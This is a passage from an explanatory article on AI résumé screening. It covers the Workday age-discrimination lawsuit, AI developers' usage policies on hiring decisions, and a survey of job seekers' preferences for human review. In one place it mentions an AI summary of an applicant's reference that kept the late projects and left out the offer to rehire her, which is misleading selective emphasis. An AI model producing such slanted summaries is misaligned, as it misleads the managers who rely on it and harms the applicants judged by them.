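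The judge left the parties to work out which scores count as a recommendation, and the answer changes how many people were denied one. Suppose the software marks 30 of the 1,000 applicants "strong", 70 "good" and 900 lower. If only "strong" counts as a recommendation, 970 people were denied one, compared with 900 if "good" also counts.

Under this definition, it doesn't matter how much weight the employer gave the score. An applicant marked "fair" belongs to the group even if the manager read the whole file, though in that case the score would probably not count as a decision under the SCHUFA ruling. Applicants who want the court to stop the practice also don't have to show that they would have got the job, only that they had to compete on unequal terms. The plaintiffs still have to prove discrimination by showing that the system significantly disadvantaged older applicants and that Workday's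 tools caused this.

In her order of 22 June 2026, Lin considered claims that the plaintiffs had added under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that they had not shown a sufficient connection to California. Lin let the claims proceed because the complaint alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its headquarters in California, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She also rejected the argument that Workday could be liable only if its customers were. Under a California Supreme Court decision, an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity.

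Lin also allowed one plaintiff to argue that the software penalises signs of illness, such as gaps for medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants and a theory based on how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added them without permission. The following month she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law, as Morse (2026) reported in *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit*.

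These orders decide whether claims may go forward, not whether they are true. When the court approved the joint age case, Workday fairly described the order as a procedural ruling "that relies on allegations, not evidence", as Duffy (2025) reported in *Lawsuit claims discrimination by Workday's hiring tech*. Workday denies discriminating. After the June 2026 order, it told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" and that its tools evaluate only job qualifications.

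The plaintiffs have since asked the court to certify a class action, which could cover applicants who never opted in. According to lawyers in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that Workday applied the same screening logic across its customers, so a court can decide for everyone at once whether the tools produce unequal results.

In its reply on 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the class action and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday as saying it is a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject and that each customer chooses which features to use and how to configure them, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It adds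 that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people.

One of Workday's arguments is that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. One might expect a difference if the tools decided who got through. But most applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so the comparison could easily miss a real effect. If a feature cut an older applicant's chance of an interview from 3% to 2%, she would expect about two interviews from 112 applications instead of three, and nobody could distinguish that gap from luck in one person's records.

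Better evidence would compare the scores and results of older and younger applicants across many employers. Workday says that the data the parties exchanged contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert neither analysed age nor gave an opinion on causation. In 2025 the judge thought graduation years and work history could often stand in for age. She has scheduled a hearing for 9 March 2027 on both of Workday's requests. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

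### What AI developers ask of their customers

A company that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose language model must also follow the rules of the company that made the model. Anthropic's usage policy, updated in September 2025, lists résumé screening and hiring tools among its high-risk uses. For these uses, a qualified professional must review the output or decision before it becomes final, and the business must tell people that AI was involved. But Anthropic limited these requirements to products that deal with consumers, not dealings between businesses. It is unclear whether they apply to a screening tool whose output only recruiters see.

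OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits customers from automating, without human review, high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, education, credit and medicine. Google's policy of December 2024 similarly bans automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as employment, unless a person supervises them. Neither policy sets a standard for review or supervision, or addresses ranking, shortlists or summaries.

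It is hard to tell what these rules require in the hiring example. If a person has to review each rejection, someone must read 900 files and the screen saves little time. If a person only has to sign off on the process, the manager can satisfy the rule without seeing any of the files. Anthropic's wording suggests that a person should review each decision, while Google's "supervision" could mean either.

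Two of these developers also publish rules on how their models should treat the people they talk to. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to steer users towards the model's own agenda, and it lists selective emphasis and leaving out relevant viewpoints as forms of steering. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models tells them not to create false impressions, including through selective emphasis or misleading framing. These passages fit the summary of Asha's reference, which kept the late projects and dropped the offer to rehire her.

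They fit it imperfectly, though, because they mainly cover models that mislead deliberately. A summary can also mislead a manager unintentionally, for example by giving too much weight to the first paragraph of a letter. Neither document specifies what a fair summary of a job applicant must include, so a company that wants its summaries to mention every past employer's view on rehiring the applicant has to write that rule itself.

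### Where job seekers draw the line

The main argument for treating screening as a decision is that it has the same effects. An applicant is out of consideration whether software or a manager rejected her. There is also evidence that reviewers often follow AI output, so a later human choice may not correct a screening error. If only the last choice counts, a company can also easily avoid its duties by adding a person at the end. Both courts worried about a version of this loophole.

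The main argument against treating screening as a decision is that almost anything can influence a decision. A search box or an alphabetical list changes which files the manager opens, yet few people think applicants should have a right to appeal over alphabetical order. Strict rules may also drive employers back to cruder methods that receive less scrutiny. A manager who read only the first 100 applications would probably miss far more strong candidates than the AI does, and nobody would audit her for bias.

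Rules that apply whenever software profiles applicants are harder to evade than rules that depend on human involvement, but they also burden employers whose managers read every application.

To learn what applicants want, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems, eight times each. They used a conjoint experiment, randomly varying six features of the systems to estimate how much each one changes the chance that someone picks a system. One feature was whether the AI decided alone, screened applicants before a human decided, or made suggestions to a human who decided.

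| Change in the hiring system | Effect on the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| A human decides after AI screening, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% of qualified applicants to 10% | +28.5 |
| Applicants can have a human re-examine a rejection | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
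| The employer gives a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | +6.8 |

Job seekers valued a human decision after AI screening about 90% as much as one after AI suggestions. The three-point gap is statistically clear but small, and it stayed about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified people. This is surprising because only the suggestion system lets a human see the applicants the AI would reject.

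This result may mean that applicants are content with a human at the end, which would support the view that screening is only preparation. But participants saw the phrase "AI screens applicants first, human decides", which doesn't mention that no human looks at those who fail the screen. Some may have assumed that a person would at least glance at every application. If so, the phrase "human decides" reassured them, and a company could use it to reassure applicants whom no human will ever consider. The study didn't ask participants what they thought happened to rejected files, so its results don't show which reading is right.

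The researchers also tested whether people value these protections because they fix mistakes, by checking whether a right to a human re-examination was worth more to them in a system that errs more often. It was not, and its value changed by less than three points in either direction as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%. Applicants may value the chance to challenge a decision for its own sake, or they may doubt that a challenge would work in a system that errs so often. The choices were hypothetical, the participants came from an online panel, and every protection was free, whereas a real re-examination takes time and effort.

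Participants' ranking of the remedies is relevant to how lawmakers choose between them, though it doesn't determine what the law should be. New York City relies mainly on the audit, which participants valued least. The GDPR gives people access to a human, which participants valued about twice as much as the audit, but only if their rejection was an automated decision.

A right to re-examination would also cover applicants the manager never sees because they weren't shortlisted. If a fifth of the 900 rejected applicants used it, she would have 180 more files to read. Those would include three of the 15 strong applicants she had lost if strong applicants were no more likely to ask than others, and about six if they were twice as likely. That is a lot of work to fill one post, but it would show the company that its screen had been turning good applicants away.
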